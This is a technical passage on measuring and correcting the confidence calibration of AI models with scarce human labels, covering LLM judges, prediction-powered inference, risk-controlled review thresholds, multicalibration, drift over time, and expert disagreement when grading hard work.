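In the example, the judge accepts 62% of answers, so θ = (0.62 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60. The confidence interval has to allow for noise in u and v as well as in a. In simulations with 1,000 judged and 200 labelled answers, intervals that did this contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw acceptance rate almost always missed it.

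This correction can be less precise than ignoring the judge. With labels drawn at random and unlimited verdicts, Lee and colleagues' condition for beating labels alone simplifies to ρ² > 0.5, and the labels are worth

$$\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2} - 1$$

times as much as they would be alone. That is exactly one less than with PPI, because PPI also uses what the labels show directly about accuracy. In the example, ρ² is almost exactly 0.5, so the correction is no better than counting the right answers among the labels. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, the twofold limit implies that this correction can never beat labels alone.

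The results on real data agree with this. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, none of the seven judges Lee and colleagues tested met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini already met it. With a tenth of the Arena comparisons as labels, the 95% intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

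Unlike plain PPI, the correction still works when accuracy differs between the labelled and unlabelled answers, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Suppose the company measures the judge on old questions where the model is right 75% of the time, then applies it to new ones where the model is right 50% of the time. The judge accepts 72.5% of the old answers, so plain PPI adds 2.5 points to the judge's acceptance rate. The judge accepts 55% of the new answers, so PPI estimates their accuracy at 57.5%. The formula with two error rates gives the correct 50%.

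Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same two rates to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit α. Let h be the share of wrong answers the judge rejects and f the share of right answers it rejects. At a failure rate of exactly α, the judge would reject α′ = f + (h − f)α of all answers. The model passes if the observed share is below

$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{N}+\frac{\alpha^2 h(1-h)}{n_{\text{wrong}}}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{n_{\text{right}}}}$$

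where the last two terms allow for uncertainty about the judge. The constant 1.645 aims to limit the chance of passing a bad model to 5%, though with few labels the actual chance can be somewhat higher.

Suppose h = 0.8, f = 0.1, the limit is 25%, and the company has 10,000 verdicts and 100 labels, 20 of them on wrong answers. Then α′ is 27.5%, but the model passes only if the judge rejects fewer than 21.9% of the answers, which corresponds to a failure rate of 17%. If the company knew h and f exactly, a failure rate of 24% would be low enough, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the 100 labels. This judge adds nothing, because a test on those labels alone would pass the model at a failure rate of about 18%.

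In simulations with 100 labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, Feng and colleagues found that their test beat a test using labels alone only when the judge was good enough, and that tests based on PPI were usually more powerful than theirs. They argue for their test because it shows how good a judge has to be to be worth using.

### Bias at each level of confidence

Measuring calibration requires knowing a model's accuracy at each level of confidence, and the judge's bias can differ between levels even if its error rates are the same at every level. The table applies the judge from the example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, to four groups of answers from a perfectly calibrated model. The last two columns show how many labels each gold label is worth with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

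| Confidence and true accuracy | Share the judge accepts | Bias | Plain PPI | PPI with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.375 | +0.125 | 1.18 | 1.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.550 | +0.050 | 1.69 | 1.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.760 | −0.040 | 1.35 | 1.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.865 | −0.085 | 0.49 | 1.25 |

The raw verdicts would make the model look overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom. A recalibration map fitted to these verdicts would pull well-calibrated scores towards the middle. Subtracting the average bias from every group would leave most of the problem, because the biases at the two ends have opposite signs.

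The judge also saves the least labeling at a confidence of 0.95, where the company needs the judge most. There, plain PPI doubles the variance because the judge makes more mistakes than the model. With the best weight, the company could measure this group's accuracy to within 3 points using about 163 labels instead of 203, provided it had many more such answers for the judge to grade. To save more than half its labels, it would need a judge that is wrong on fewer than 5% of these answers.

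If the judge's two error rates are the same at every confidence level, labels from all levels can help estimate them, and the formula with u and v can correct each group separately. But a judge trained on similar text may make the same confident mistakes as the model. Suppose a group has a confidence of 0.95 and a true accuracy of 0.80, and the judge accepts 70% of its wrong answers instead of the usual 20%. The judge then accepts 86% of the group, and the formula gives an accuracy of 94%. The group appears well calibrated even though it is 15 points overconfident, and only gold labels from that group would reveal the error.

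Even when each group's estimate is unbiased, sampling noise inflates the ECE. A judge that doubles the effective number of labels reduces this noise by a factor of √2. For a perfectly calibrated model with 400 labels in ten groups, the average ECE would fall from about 0.05 to 0.035.

### Setting a review threshold with a guarantee

The company might prefer a guarantee to an estimate, for example that at most 5% of all answers are both wrong and unreviewed. Risk control starts from a strict confidence threshold, at which staff review nearly everything, and lowers it in steps. At each step it computes an upper confidence bound on the share of answers that are wrong and unreviewed, and it stops before the bound reaches 5%. With few labels the bound is loose, so the procedure stops early and staff review more answers than necessary.

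In *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024) use a model's verdicts on unlabelled data to tighten the bound. They tested this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with a classifier that gave each image a set of possible labels. The sets had to contain the true label at least 85% of the time, and the procedure was allowed to miss this target in up to 10% of runs. In place of the missing labels, they used the classifier's top choice, which was right about 81% of the time.

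Treating those choices as gold labels made the sets too small to meet the target. A version of PPI based on the normal approximation gave smaller sets than using the labels alone, but with 130 labels it missed the target in 18% of runs. Two other versions kept the guarantee. The one designed for yes-or-no losses did best with few labels, and the more general one became better once there were a few thousand.

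The yes-or-no version adds together two bounds, one from unlabelled data on the error rate according to the judge, and one from gold labels on the share of errors the judge misses. Each comes from a simple count, so exact binomial limits apply even to small samples. But the method doesn't subtract the judge's false alarms. This didn't loosen the bound on ImageNet, where the stand-in labels could miss errors but never mark a right answer as wrong. A judge that rejects 10% of right answers would be a poor choice for the company. If 60% of answers go out unreviewed and 95% of those are right, false alarms alone would add 5.7 points to the bound, more than the 5% allowed.

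### Combining several judges

A panel of judges could follow the truth more closely than one judge, which would raise ρ and improve the probability for each answer. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues against keeping only the most accurate judges. With enough labels, adding a judge cannot worsen the best possible prediction, because the method can ignore it. A judge right 30% of the time is as informative as one right 70% of the time, since its verdicts can be reversed. On RewardBench, which contains pairs of a better and a worse response, Li reports that the full panel of 104 judges reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300.

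Those numbers are a doubtful guide to label budgets. On JudgeBench, a similar benchmark, the panel was right 74% of the time before recalibration, yet its log loss afterwards was only 0.016. A loss that low requires predictions that are almost always right and almost certain, and recalibration barely changed the order in which the panel's predictions ranked. The most likely explanation is that the correct answer was on the same side in nearly all the pairs, so the recalibration map could learn to choose that side whatever the judges' verdicts were. A company whose answers are a mix of right and wrong could not expect the same result.

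Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, examine how many more labels a panel needs as judges are added. The most flexible way to combine judges is a joint table, which gives every pattern of verdicts its own probability. Seven yes-or-no judges produce up to 128 patterns, and each needs several labels. A weighted vote needs fewer labels because it fits only about one quantity per judge, but it can't represent cases where one judge's verdict changes the meaning of another's.

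Zhu and colleagues compared joint tables with simpler ways of combining up to seven judges on four benchmarks. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The table shows Brier scores for three of the benchmarks. LLMBar tests whether judges can tell which response follows an instruction, and Arena100K contains votes from Chatbot Arena.

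| Benchmark | Labels for fitting | Other labels used to choose the panel | Joint table | Simpler methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 | 600 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| RewardBench | 800 | 600 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| LLMBar | 20 | 200 | 0.226 | 0.229 |
| LLMBar | 300 | 200 | 0.203 | 0.186 |
| Arena100K | 50 | 400 | 0.240 | 0.238 |
| Arena100K | 400 | 400 | 0.233 | 0.232 |

On Arena100K, neither approach did much better than giving every response a probability of 0.5, which scores 0.25. More labels helped little there, presumably because the judges' verdicts are weak predictors of which response users will prefer.

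Joint tables can be the better choice when the judges' verdicts interact strongly. In an artificial test where the truth depended on the combination of six verdicts, 77% of new answers had a pattern of verdicts not found among the first 16 labels. By 512 labels every pattern had occurred, and with 1,024 labels the table's squared error had fallen from 0.224 to 0.061. The real benchmarks showed little sign of such interactions.

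Besides the labels for fitting, Zhu and colleagues used 100 to 300 labels to order the judges and the same number to choose among the fitted combinations. For moderate budgets they suggest a 1:2:1 split, so a company with 400 labels would use 100 to order the judges, 200 to fit the combinations and 100 to choose one. It would need more labels to measure how well the chosen combination works.

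## Subgroups, new tasks and changing conditions

A model can be overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another, and the two errors partly cancel in an overall score. In Khan and Misri's data, the ECE was 0.073 over all 1,065 questions but averaged 0.143 across the four question groups. The last column of the table shows each group's gap multiplied by its share of the questions.

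| Question group | Questions | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to the overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to five options | 681 | −0.054 | −0.035 |
| Eleven or more options | 270 | +0.225 | +0.057 |
| Rating on a scale | 89 | +0.083 | +0.007 |
| Yes or no | 25 | −0.117 | −0.003 |
| All | 1,065 | +0.027 | |

The two largest groups needed temperatures of 0.75 and 4.20. A single temperature fitted to all questions was 2.43, and it raised the overall ECE to 0.173. It also lowered the log loss from 0.694 to 0.660, probably because log loss penalises near-certain mistakes heavily and a high temperature makes those predictions less confident. A company that tracked only the log loss would have thought the correction had worked. With a separate temperature for each group, the overall ECE fell to 0.039.

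Treating the groups separately matters even more when setting a review threshold. Khan and Misri looked for the lowest confidence at which the accepted answers would be wrong at most 10% of the time. With one threshold on the original scores, only 6.9% of answers went out unreviewed, because the threshold had to exclude the confident mistakes on questions with many options. After the separate corrections, one threshold let through 46.3%. A separate threshold for each group on the original scores let through almost as many, 45.4%, so the gain came from separating the groups, not from the temperatures. Both error rates were slightly above the target, at 10.5% and 10.3%.

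Correcting groups separately can also change which 400 answers the company reviews, because it can move a whole group up or down relative to the others.

Smaller groups can have their own calibration errors. Among the questions with three to five options, the model was underconfident by 22 points in Japanese and overconfident by 15 in Arabic. Each language had only about 27 questions, which gives a standard error of about 9 points, so part of that range is chance. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) gives an example in which the ECE is 0.02 on five MMLU subjects combined but higher on each subject alone. Chance may explain part of this difference too, because MMLU averages about 250 test questions per subject, and even a perfectly calibrated model can have an ECE of about 0.06 on a sample that small. However, the paper reports the same pattern on a second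 dataset with larger samples.

### Calibration within every group

Correcting each group separately is difficult when groups overlap. Suppose the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.70, and the four combinations in this invented table are equally common.

| Accuracy | New customers | Existing customers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund questions | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Other questions | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
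| All questions | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The model is calibrated on refund questions, on other questions, for new customers and for existing customers. But it is 20 points too confident about refund questions from new customers. To find this error, the company has to check that combination as a separate group.

Multicalibration requires calibration within every group of a chosen family G. Let g(x) be 1 if question x belongs to group g and 0 otherwise, c(x) the confidence, and y the verdict. The multicalibration error is

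$$\max_{g \in G}\; \sum_{v} \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,g(x)\,\mathbf{1}[c(x)=v]\,(v-y)\,\big]\Big|$$

where v runs over the confidence values that the model uses. For a single group, the sum equals its ECE multiplied by its share of all questions. A limit of 0.05 therefore means little for small groups. If 5% of the questions are about tax and the model gets all of them wrong with full confidence, their error is exactly 0.05.

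*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows how many labels are needed to learn a predictor with a calibration error of at most ε. Overall calibration needs on the order of 1/ε² labels, since a predictor can output the average accuracy every time. Calibration within a fixed number of groups also needs on the order of 1/ε². If the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, the requirement rises to about 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.05, 1/ε² is 400 and 1/ε³ is 8,000, though the actual label counts also depend on unknown constants.

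The extra factor of 1/ε comes from a worst case with about 1/ε kinds of question, each with its own accuracy. The groups overlap so that a predictor can be calibrated on all of them only by estimating nearly every accuracy to within about ε. Each estimate takes about 1/ε² labels. At ε = 0.05, that is about 20 kinds of question with about 400 labels each.

A fixed number of groups can also require many labels. Ten overlapping groups can divide the questions into as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the simplest method estimates the accuracy of each one. At 400 labels per combination, that takes up to about 410,000 labels. Ten groups that do not overlap form only ten combinations, plus one for questions outside all of them, so a company with a few clear question types needs far fewer labels than the general theory suggests.

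The company might instead want calibration for every group that a small decision tree could define from its customers' attributes. There are too many such groups to list. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) measures the richness of a collection of groups by its VC dimension d, the largest number of questions that the collection can split in every possible way. An algorithm with unlimited computing time needs on the order of 1/ε³ + d/ε² labels. A practical algorithm, which uses an ordinary learning routine to search for badly calibrated groups, needs about d/ε³ labels when d is at least about 1/ε. With d = 20 and ε = 0.05, the two expressions equal 16,000 and 160,000.

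Okoroafor also proves lower bounds for estimating the multicalibration error of an existing predictor, as a regulator might want to do. For a predictor with m distinct confidence values, about (d + m)/ε² labels are enough, and at least on the order of √d/ε² are necessary. For swap multicalibration, a stricter version that uses the worst group at each confidence value separately, about md/ε² labels are enough, and at least on the order of √(md)/ε² are necessary.

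Okoroafor proves the lower bounds only for ε below about 0.001, so they show how the number of labels needed grows rather than how many to collect at ε = 0.05. For instance, quadrupling a family's VC dimension doubles the minimum. Estimating the ordinary error can also take an impractical amount of computing time even with enough labels, and for some families it is harder than learning a multicalibrated predictor.

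Predicting more than a probability takes still more samples. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that predicts each patient's length of stay, its variability and its skewness. Calibrating all three within every group takes about 1/ε⁵ samples, or 3.2 million at ε = 0.05.

### Few-shot recalibration

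Li, Khandelwal and Guu's method adapts confidence to a new mix of questions using about 20 examples. "Few-shot" often refers to labelled examples, but these are unlabelled, as Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) correctly report in their survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. The gold labels come earlier, when the method trains a recalibration model on other questions:

1. Take a collection of labelled questions sorted by subject, and create 20,000 random mixtures, such as 80% algebra and 20% virology.
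2. For each mixture, use the labels to compute a precision curve, which gives the share of answers above each confidence threshold that are correct.
3. Train a second language model to predict this curve from 20 questions drawn from the mixture, without their labels. The loss penalises overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates.

In use, the second model takes 20 new questions and predicts their precision curve, from which one can calculate the accuracy at each level of confidence. Suppose the predicted precision is 90% for the 60 answers with confidence above 0.9, and 80% for the 100 answers with confidence above 0.8. Then 54 of the 60 and 80 of the 100 should be correct. That leaves 26 correct answers among the 40 between the thresholds, an accuracy of 65%.

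Li and colleagues compared this with temperature scaling on new mixtures of MMLU subjects. The table shows ECE.

| Correction | PaLM2-Large | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| One temperature from the training questions | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| Temperature from the 20 new questions, with labels | 0.079 | 0.120 |
| Few-shot recalibration from the 20 new questions, without labels | 0.053 | 0.074 |

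Li and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on 20 gold labels made PaLM2-Large's calibration worse, which seems to contradict Khan and Misri's success with ten labels per group. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues chose the temperature with the lowest ECE on the 20 questions, while Khan and Misri minimised log loss. With so few labels, ECE is mostly noise. PaLM2-Large was also fairly well calibrated to begin with, so a noisy correction could easily add more error than it removed.

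The recalibration model was also better at choosing thresholds. For PaLM2-Large on MMLU, its threshold reached the target of 90% precision in 85% of mixtures, compared with 47% for thresholds set from the 20 labelled questions. The test mixtures were new, but their subjects also appeared in training. On XNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence implies another, Li and colleagues completely held out ten combinations of language and genre. The model's success rate there was 74%, compared with 63% for a single threshold based on the training data.

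The method identifies what the new questions are about and applies what the training labels showed about similar ones. It would help the company if tax questions suddenly became more common, but not if the tax rule changed, because the questions would look the same as before.

### Calibrators carried to new tasks

A recalibration map usually loses some of its value on new questions. Khan and Misri's 1,065 questions come from seven test sets. When they fitted temperatures to a random part of all seven sets, the correction improved calibration for 31 of 33 versions of the model. When they fitted temperatures to six sets and tested them on the seventh, it improved calibration for only 21. For the original model, the ECE after correction, averaged over question groups, was 0.073 in the random test and 0.099 when the test set was left out of the fitting. One language model wrote all seven sets,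 so a company's new questions might differ more from the ones used for fitting.

A larger change can make a predictor useless. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe that estimates whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The probe's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data but 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, its accuracy was 13.8% with the original threshold and 86.8% with a threshold chosen on the new data. The two accuracies add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests that the first threshold put nearly every case in one class and the second put nearly every case in the other. The higher accuracy may therefore come from one class being more common, not from the probe telling the cases apart.

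Sometimes a model's confidence scores on new data are mostly just too high or too low, and rescaling them removes most of the error. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested a small decision model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. The model's ECE was 0.213, compared with less than 0.04 on ordinary sentence pairs. Fitting a temperature on labelled HANS examples reduced it to 0.042.

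CalibFormer is a calibrator designed for use on new tasks without retraining. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, built it for models that learn to classify texts from labelled examples in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains 20 labelled customer messages, followed by a new one. CalibFormer checks the model's prediction for each example, based only on the examples before it, against the label. A small network with 0.61 million parameters uses the model's confidence in these predictions, and whether each was correct, to estimate the chance that the prediction for the new message is correct.

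The network's inputs are numbers, such as the model's two highest probabilities and whether its previous prediction was right, rather than the messages themselves. This makes it possible to use the same network for different tasks and models. Dhar and colleagues trained it on three models and ten tasks, then tested it on four other models and eight other tasks. It reduced the average ECE by 41% to 73%, depending on the model and on how they selected the examples. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with randomly chosen examples, the ECE fell from 12.2% to 4.5%.

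CalibFormer also beat a temperature fitted to the same examples. Like CORDIAL, it starts with information about how models tend to be miscalibrated, so it has less to learn from the 20 labels. A company that already puts examples in its prompts would have collected those labels anyway. The method applies only to classification, so it could be used for sorting customer messages by topic but not for judging free-text answers. Kapoor and colleagues' predictors and EliCal are better candidates for free-text answers because both carried over to some new question formats.

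### Decay over time

Calibration does not seem to decay at a steady rate. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, tested three ad-click prediction models on ten days of records with 40 million labelled cases. No model's ECE rose steadily with the number of days since training.

Liu also refitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the latest six hours of data. This made calibration worse in about a third of cases, although each fit used at least 620,000 labels. For example, all three models predicted too few clicks one evening and too many the following day, so a correction based on the evening raised predictions that were already too high.

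Fitting on the latest 12 hours reduced harmful corrections from 13–17 out of 36 to 3–5, while fitting on 24 hours was worse than on 12. Using only 5% of the cases from those 12 hours kept 88% of the gain, so the period the labels covered mattered more than their number. The ECE was already below 0.01 in many of these tests, much lower than is typical for language models, so there was little error to remove. But timing probably matters for the company too, and 50 labels spread over a month should give a better correction than 50 from one afternoon.

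Calibration can get much worse within days when new kinds of cases appear. In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) trained several models to detect attacks in network traffic and tested them on later days. Their ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40, largely because the later traffic contained a type of attack that was missing from the training data. Ranking also got worse, with the best model reaching an AUROC of 0.73 on the later days, compared with nearly 1 when training and test cases came from the same days.

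*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes similar damage to the ranking in film recommendations, where a system was more confident about people and films with many past ratings. As tastes changed, many of those ratings became outdated, so high confidence no longer meant that a prediction was reliable. Adding information about the ratings' age helped but did not fully restore the ranking.

When only the mix of cases changes, unlabelled data can provide part of the correction. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, give the example of a bank that sorts messages by topic. Complaints make up 10% of messages until a service outage raises their share to 40%. If the model's probabilities were right for the old mix, the correction multiplies each one by the ratio of the new frequency to the old and rescales the results:

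$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

A message with a 50% chance of being a complaint under the old mix now has a chance of 0.5 × 4 / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.67), or about 86%. The bank can estimate the new frequencies without labels by starting with a guess, correcting the probabilities, averaging them to get a better guess, and repeating.

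Iqbal and colleagues tested this on Jev, a commercial decision model, by changing the class frequencies in five datasets. The correction reduced ECE by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, and had no clear effect on the other three. Recalibration with labels reduced the error much further. Before the frequencies changed, Jev's ECE was already 0.095 on financial news and 0.279 on hate speech, so most of the error had another cause.

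Recalibrating on gold labels from the new period can be effective if the model still ranks cases well. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.07 to 0.08 on later loans, which fell to between 0.005 and 0.03 after recalibration on labels from the same period. A lender would not have those labels when it needed them, because it takes time to find out whether a borrower will repay, and by then conditions may have changed again.

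### After a model update

Updating a model can make an old correction harmful. Khan and Misri found that the original model needed a temperature of 4.20 on questions with eleven or more options, while 30 of the 33 versions they tested needed one between 0.8 and 1.25. Suppose an updated model is calibrated and gives one of 12 options a probability of 0.95, with the remaining 0.05 spread evenly over the other 11. Applying the old temperature would reduce its confidence in that option to 0.24.

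Some updates have a smaller effect. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) follows a language model through repeated training on its own output. The model ended up overconfident by about 5 points with a temperature fitted before the first round, but its ability to rank answers hardly changed. Its ECE was 0.090 with the old temperature and 0.089 with one refitted on labels, so new labels would have barely improved calibration. Several methods meant to counter the side effects of self-training changed the model's confidence much more.

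Refitting with Khan and Misri's ten labels per group would take little labeling, but the software supplied with Laya fits a group's temperature only when the group has at least 2,000 labels. That may be why none of the 30 retrained versions came with temperatures for individual groups.

A change that affects only one topic can take many labels to notice. Suppose the company has ten equally common topics, the model is right 90% of the time on each, and a rule change lowers its accuracy on one topic to 40%. Overall accuracy drops only from 90% to 85%. Detecting that drop takes about 470 random labels, by the earlier formula for telling two accuracies apart.

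If the company instead labels 12 answers from each topic and investigates any topic with seven or fewer correct, it needs only 120 labels. It misses the change about 6% of the time and raises a false alarm in about 4% of rounds when nothing has changed. This works only if the company has already separated the affected topic from the others. If the rule change affected a small part of every topic, checking each topic separately would not have this advantage.

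## Overseeing work whose correctness is costly to establish

Staff might check 120 answers about refunds in a day or two, but checking 120 treatment plans, legal opinions or mathematical proofs could take months, and it may be impossible to tell whether some of them are correct.

### Why the labels are missing

Expert time is the most familiar obstacle. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's evaluation of models on tasks from real occupations, experts took more than an hour on average to grade each comparison between pieces of work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) reports that reviewing one model output took 109 minutes on average, and that reviewing the tasks while building the evaluation cost roughly $566,000 at ordinary wages, or about $86 per review. Specialists can cost far more. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.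 At $500 an hour, a 109-minute review would cost about $900.

Other labels are cheap but arrive late. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and the age they had already reached. The models also gave their confidence that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a 25-year-old, the outcome could be 60 years away. The researchers avoided the wait by computing the true probability from official US life tables. For a predicted age k, a margin of r years, a current age a and sex s, it is

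$$p(k,r \mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

where S is the chance of surviving from age a to age i, and q the chance of dying at age i. This probability is more informative than a single outcome, which would only be right or wrong. But it requires records of many similar cases that have already ended, and a new treatment has no such records.

Sometimes experts give verdicts promptly but disagree. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Most cases had only two graders, so a split usually left no majority. Even detecting a disagreement requires a second grader, which at least doubles the cost of a label.

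The fourth obstacle is work that reviewers cannot check because there is too much of it or it is too hard. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. A referee who needed a week for each manuscript would take about 14 years to read them all. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that there is too little human attention to do this for such a volume of work.

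Formal verification removes part of this obstacle. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 open problems on a budget of $300 per problem. A computer checked every solution, so nobody had to referee the proofs for correctness. No comparable checker exists for treatment plans or legal opinions.

### When experts disagree

Suppose 70% of physicians would approve a certain kind of answer. A majority vote marks every such answer as correct, so a recalibration map fitted to the votes assigns these answers a confidence near 100%, even though a physician chosen at random would reject 30% of them.

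*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* demonstrates this with artificial data in which one of three groups has a 70–30 split. Fitting a temperature to majority votes lowered the ECE measured against those votes from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE measured against individual opinions from 6.26% to 9.64%. A company that used majority votes for both fitting and checking would have thought its calibration had improved.

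The same problem appeared on photographs with about 51 opinions each and on sentence pairs with 100 opinions each. The table shows ECE against individual opinions for each of three ways of fitting a temperature.

| Data and model | Majority votes | One random opinion per item | All opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | 4.29% | 1.45% | 1.51% |
| Photographs, ViT-B/16 | 4.48% | 0.81% | 0.85% |
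| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa-Large | 10.55% | 2.82% | 3.22% |
| Sentence pairs, DeBERTa-v3 | 11.63% | 3.20% | 3.45% |

As mentioned earlier, the difference between using one opinion per item and using all of them was at most 0.6 percentage points. For the photographs, one opinion per item means collecting 5,000 opinions instead of about 255,000. One opinion is enough because the expected loss is the same in both cases:

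$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[-\log q_a\right]=-\sum_k \pi_k \log q_k$$

Here π is the distribution of opinions on an item, a is one opinion drawn from it, and q is the model's probabilities. Using single opinions adds noise, which has little effect when one temperature is fitted to thousands of items but would matter more with 50. Fitting a more flexible map to majority votes did not help, because they were still the wrong target. The study's evidence on medicine is weaker, because the researchers simulated the opinions on skin images from typical rates of confusion between diagnoses.

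Replacing a few unusual graders would have done little to reduce disagreement in HealthBench. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Disagreement was concentrated on borderline answers. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Supplying the missing details before asking for a verdict might therefore make some labels more reliable, though missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

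These splits also limit how accurate any confidence can be. Two randomly chosen physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, so if π is the share of physicians who would approve an answer, 2π(1 − π) averages 0.22 across answers. Even a predictor that always output the exact value of π would have a Brier score of 0.11 on single verdicts, compared with 0.18 for always predicting the average approval rate of 77%. A confidence of 99% is justified only for answers that nearly every physician would approve.

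### Judging single claims instead of whole answers

Confirming that a 50-page proof is correct may be impossible for a reviewer who could still judge whether one counterexample refutes one step. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, built a way of comparing models on this difference:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. The other models look for faults, and a single confirmed fault removes the question.
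2. A second model answers the question. The first either accepts the answer or names a specific error and gives evidence for it, such as a counterexample or a failed calculation.
3. The two models can debate the alleged error for up to five turns each. Models that are not involved then vote on it, and a unanimous verdict stands.
4. If the vote is split, people judge that one claim.

Marro and colleagues applied this to eight models and 352 mathematical questions, which produced 2,464 answers. The human judges, all with a master's degree or doctorate, spent about 90 hours in total, or just over two minutes per answer. The resulting ranking of models agreed fairly well with their results in mathematics competitions. It hardly changed when weaker models, including GPT-3.5, replaced the human judges.

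As gold labels, these verdicts work in only one direction. A confirmed error shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer with no confirmed error may contain one that nobody found. If a share e of the answers is wrong and the critics find a share d of those, the share with confirmed errors is

$$u = e \times d$$

With u = 3% and d = 60%, 5% of the answers are wrong. If d is unknown, u gives only a lower limit on the error rate, so the procedure can disprove a claim of 99% accuracy but cannot establish one.

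Marro and colleagues found signs of missed errors. About 4.2% of pairs of surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The share was 14–18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. The low figure for frontier models is only partly reassuring, because models that make the same mistake do not contradict each other.

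Checking every step can also miss what an answer leaves out. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that helps students check their proofs by translating them into a formal language. Experts judged about 90% of the individual steps in 137 proofs to be correct, but only 56 of the proofs (41%) were fully correct. Of the rest, 57 contained a wrong step, and 24 had only correct steps but were incomplete. Marro and colleagues partly address this by letting critics object that an answer omits an essential argument.

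Critics become less informative once authors have used them too. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports on a search for counterexamples in 793 papers. The search found a major error in 6% of the papers from before August 2026 and in 1.5% of those from August and September. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain the drop. If authors remove the errors that such a search can find, the remaining errors will mostly be ones it misses.

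### From easy questions to hard ones

An overseer who cannot get labels on difficult work may calibrate on easier work and hope that the correction carries over. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GSMHard, a version with larger numbers. Llama-3.1-8B solved 82% of GSM8K and 35% of GSMHard. The table shows the ECE of the model's token probabilities after isotonic regression.

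| Labels used for fitting | ECE on GSM8K | ECE on GSMHard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.166 | 0.622 |
| GSM8K | 0.056 | 0.413 |
| GSMHard | 0.355 | 0.064 |

The raw scores were close to 1 on both sets. A map fitted on GSM8K lowered them to about 0.8, which is still far too high for GSMHard. A map fitted on GSMHard lowered them much further and made the model badly underconfident on the easy GSM8K problems. For Qwen3-4B, the GSM8K map removed even less of the error on GSMHard, reducing ECE only from 0.298 to 0.264.

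Fifty labels from a well-chosen set improved calibration substantially. Ma and colleagues found that hard sets needed fewer labels than easy ones, because a small random sample of hard questions contains more confident mistakes. A few dozen expert verdicts on hard work may therefore be more useful than thousands of quick verdicts on easy work.

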